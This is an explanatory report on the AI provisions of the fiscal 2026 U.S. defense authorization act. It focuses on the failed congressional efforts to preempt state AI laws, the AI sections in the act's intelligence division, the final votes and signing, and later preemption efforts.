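The $900.6 billion total reported elsewhere includes $10.0 billion for defense-related activities outside the NDAA's jurisdiction, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's breakdown. Only the total without that $10.0 billion can be compared directly with the House and Senate bills' totals.

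The negotiators had to keep, rewrite or drop each policy provision. The House's pilot program for AI in vehicle maintenance, for example, stayed in the bill. Some AI requirements ended up far from the act's AI subtitle. *The FY26 NDAA*, a summary by the House Armed Services Committee's majority, mentions a direction to prioritize AI in mental health care for service members. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* (2025), by the committee's Democrats, lists a report on the department's plan to put AI centers on military bases, including the energy and water they would use. Neither summary identifies the chamber that proposed these items.

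The explanatory statement, which Rogers submitted, has the same legal effect as a conference committee's statement. But it does not help explain the largest AI dispute of the negotiations, which was over a proposal in neither bill.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

#### The Senate's vote in July

The proposal called for preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state law. Republicans had already tried this once in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led an effort to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to ban state regulation of AI for ten years.

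Provisions in that kind of bill must concern spending or revenue, so supporters tied the ban to federal funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), the bill offered $500 million for AI development through a federal broadband program but denied it to states that regulated AI companies heavily. Democratic opponents said the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back part of the program's existing $42.45 billion.

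Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have exempted some laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99–1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July, as Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban. (Some later accounts name Cruz, who in fact voted to remove it.)

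The 99–1 vote, which opponents of preemption cited for the rest of the year, overstates how many senators rejected the idea. Cruz voted with the majority even though he still favored preemption. He said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group opposed the ban, also thought it had looked capable of surviving only hours earlier. Once the compromise collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting for a provision that was certain to lose.

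#### The revival in November

On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted the defense bill to ban enforcement of state AI laws. Mitchell (2025), in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges as defense policy bill moves to*, placed the effort in the "endgame" of the House–Senate negotiations. Both chambers had already passed their bills without such a ban, but negotiators working outside a formal conference could still add one.

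President Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next evening. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, led the lobbying in Congress. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

Members of both parties opposed the proposal. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The threat was credible because ending debate in the Senate would take 60 votes and Republicans had fewer. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, had opposed the summer version as a violation of states' rights, and 17 Republican governors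 had opposed it too.

On 26 November, 81 House Democrats sent the leaders of both chambers a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), objecting to both the policy and the use of the defense bill to pass it. They argued that this would "quietly jam through" an idea the Senate had already rejected and bypass the committees that would normally examine it. The signers included Ro Khanna and Sara Jacobs, the two members who had voted against the defense bill in committee.

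The most important resistance probably came from members of the two Armed Services Committees, whose leaders controlled the text. A Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal (2025) reports this resistance in both chambers but does not name the members or give their reasons. They may have disliked the policy or wanted to protect a bill that needed Democratic votes.

On 2 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still looking for wording that "preserves states' rights", and that both sides were "kind of dug in". Later that day Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that supporters of preemption were looking at other bills. The compromise text, released on 7 December, did not include preemption.

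Along with preemption, the negotiators left out renewals of a federal technology fund and two cybersecurity programs, all three of which were close to expiring.

#### A proposal with no published text

Supporters appear never to have published a draft. Adams (2025) wrote on 2 December that the exact language was still unknown, although Cruz and Scalise had reportedly been showing wording to colleagues. Two days later, after the attempt had ended, Broadband Breakfast still could not report what the text would have been.

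This makes it hard to know what Congress turned down. StateScoop described a ban on enforcing state AI laws, much like the summer proposal. Bloomberg reported that some proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. These are different policies, and members who opposed one might have accepted the other.

#### The arguments on each side

Supporters of a single federal standard argued mainly that state laws made compliance costly, because a company that sells one AI product nationwide has to satisfy every state in which it operates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The worry had some basis, since state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, though far fewer bills become law. Supporters also argued that state rules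 would slow American companies and help China catch up. The industry directed most of its lobbying at rules under consideration in New York and California. Trump also complained that some states were trying to build left-wing ideology into AI models.

Opponents replied that Congress had no comparable protections to replace the state laws. The 81 Democrats pointed to Utah, which in 2024 passed a law on disclosing the use of generative AI and updated it a year later to address mental health chatbots. They also cited California's SB 53, which sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. Anthropic had endorsed that law, and OpenAI and Meta had made favorable statements about it. This is good evidence that large developers can accept a well-designed state law, but it does not rebut Altman's point about complying with fifty different state laws.

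Republican opponents emphasized children, creative work and local control. Blackburn said states had protected children and entertainers while Congress failed to legislate. DeSantis also cited data centers' use of power and water. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, had written in June that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

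Much of the disagreement depends on what would replace the state laws. A ban on state regulation would free companies from the patchwork of state rules even if Congress wrote none of its own, but most of the opponents' objections were to a ban without federal rules to replace the state laws. A strong federal law would meet those objections, though it could still prevent states from responding quickly to new problems the way Utah had.

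The Democrats also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. As the letter reports it, the finding does not show whether those adults wanted federal or state rules.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the failure to the lack of a meaningful federal standard. It says supporters' opening position united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in opposition. This explanation fits the public objections well but is less complete for the last days, when some proposals reportedly did include federal standards. Those proposals may have been too weak or too late, and resistance on the defense committees may have been enough to defeat any version.

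### AI text from the intelligence committees

Other AI provisions reached the act through committees that do not write the defense bill. As the Senate Armed Services Committee reported it in July, S. 2296 had four divisions, while the enacted law has eight. The added ones cover the State Department, intelligence, the Coast Guard and a collection of other matters. The intelligence division contains four sections on AI:

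| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 6601 | Security guidance for AI |
| 6602 | Development and use of AI by intelligence agencies |
| 6603 | Applying the agencies' AI policies to publicly available models on classified systems |
| 6604 | Ban on DeepSeek on intelligence systems |

The division began as two separate bills. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) dates from 29 July. The defense bill that the Senate passed in October already included an intelligence authorization act, but that version may not have contained all four AI sections.

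The House committee also contributed. Section 405 of its bill (House Intelligence Committee, 2025) has the same heading as the enacted DeepSeek ban. The committee's printed report is stamped 9 December, two days after the compromise came out. The House therefore probably did not include an intelligence act in the defense bill it passed in September, although that bill could have contained individual sections. Two other AI sections of the House intelligence bill, on training models with classified data and on faster review of AI tools, have no counterpart among the enacted headings. Negotiators may have dropped them or folded them into section 6602 or 6603.

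Section 6602 opens with a provision on chief AI officers for the intelligence agencies, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*. It also requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Each agency head must track and evaluate how the agency's AI performs.

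The intelligence committees wrote their own explanatory statement for this division, so Rogers's statement does not explain these sections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* adds detail to section 6602. The committees believe an agency evaluating an AI system should at least document where the system's training data came from, when that information is readily available. The agency should also test the system in real-world conditions and set conditions for retraining or retiring it. They also advise agencies to avoid publicly available models found to contain information about Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully.

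These expectations go further than the statute's general duty to track and evaluate, but they are weaker in form. The committees call the first group their "view" and the advice about unlawfully obtained data their "sense", while elsewhere in the document they "direct" officials to act. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the act authorizes for AI in intelligence work, because the committees' decisions on intelligence programs are in a classified annex, whose spending schedule has the force of law.

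### Final votes and signature

The House passed the compromise 312–112 on 10 December under H.Res. 936, after rejecting the minority's motion to commit 209–216. The compromise received 81 more yes votes than the House's own version had in September, which suggests that the negotiators had made enough concessions to win over many Democrats. Adding preemption could have put some of those votes at risk.

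On 15 December, the Senate voted 76–20 to limit debate, according to The Lobby, and on 17 December it agreed to the House text 77–20. Trump signed it the next day.

Trump had asked Congress to put preemption in the bill, but he did not make it a condition of his signature. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025), issued on 9 December, three weeks after his request, strongly supported the bill and said that he would sign it as it stood. It praised provisions on drones, munitions and diversity programs, among others, but did not mention AI or the missing preemption language.

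The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), which accompanied the signature, does not mention AI either. Most of it lists sections that Trump considered intrusions on his constitutional powers. The list omits the four intelligence sections on AI and the main Pentagon ones, including section 1535 on the AI futures committee and section 1061 on autonomous weapons waivers.

The statement objects twice to section 8521, which appears to contain the main text of the COINS Act, the law limiting investment in Chinese technology. It objects first to giving Congress privileged information and second to having to recommend legislation. Neither objection challenges the investment limits, but the administration could rely on the first to withhold material from reports to Congress.

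### Preemption after the defense bill

StateScoop reported that Trump promised a "ONE RULE" executive order as the compromise text came out. He signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December, the day after the House passed the defense bill.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so a draft order that circulated in November would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It would also have withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". These funds were the money left after states had paid for their broadband construction projects, about $21 billion in total.

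Members of Congress also kept working on preemption outside the defense bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft framework for regulating AI that would override state laws for three years. Trahan had signed the Democrats' letter against a moratorium about six months earlier. The two positions are compatible because the signers had objected to blocking state laws without a meaningful federal alternative and had offered to work on federal legislation. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

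The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy organization that has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025.

The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 does not appear to have carried a new attempt to block state AI laws so far. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. The lack of an attempt by then is weak evidence about the final law, because in 2025 Scalise revived preemption only after both chambers had passed their bills.
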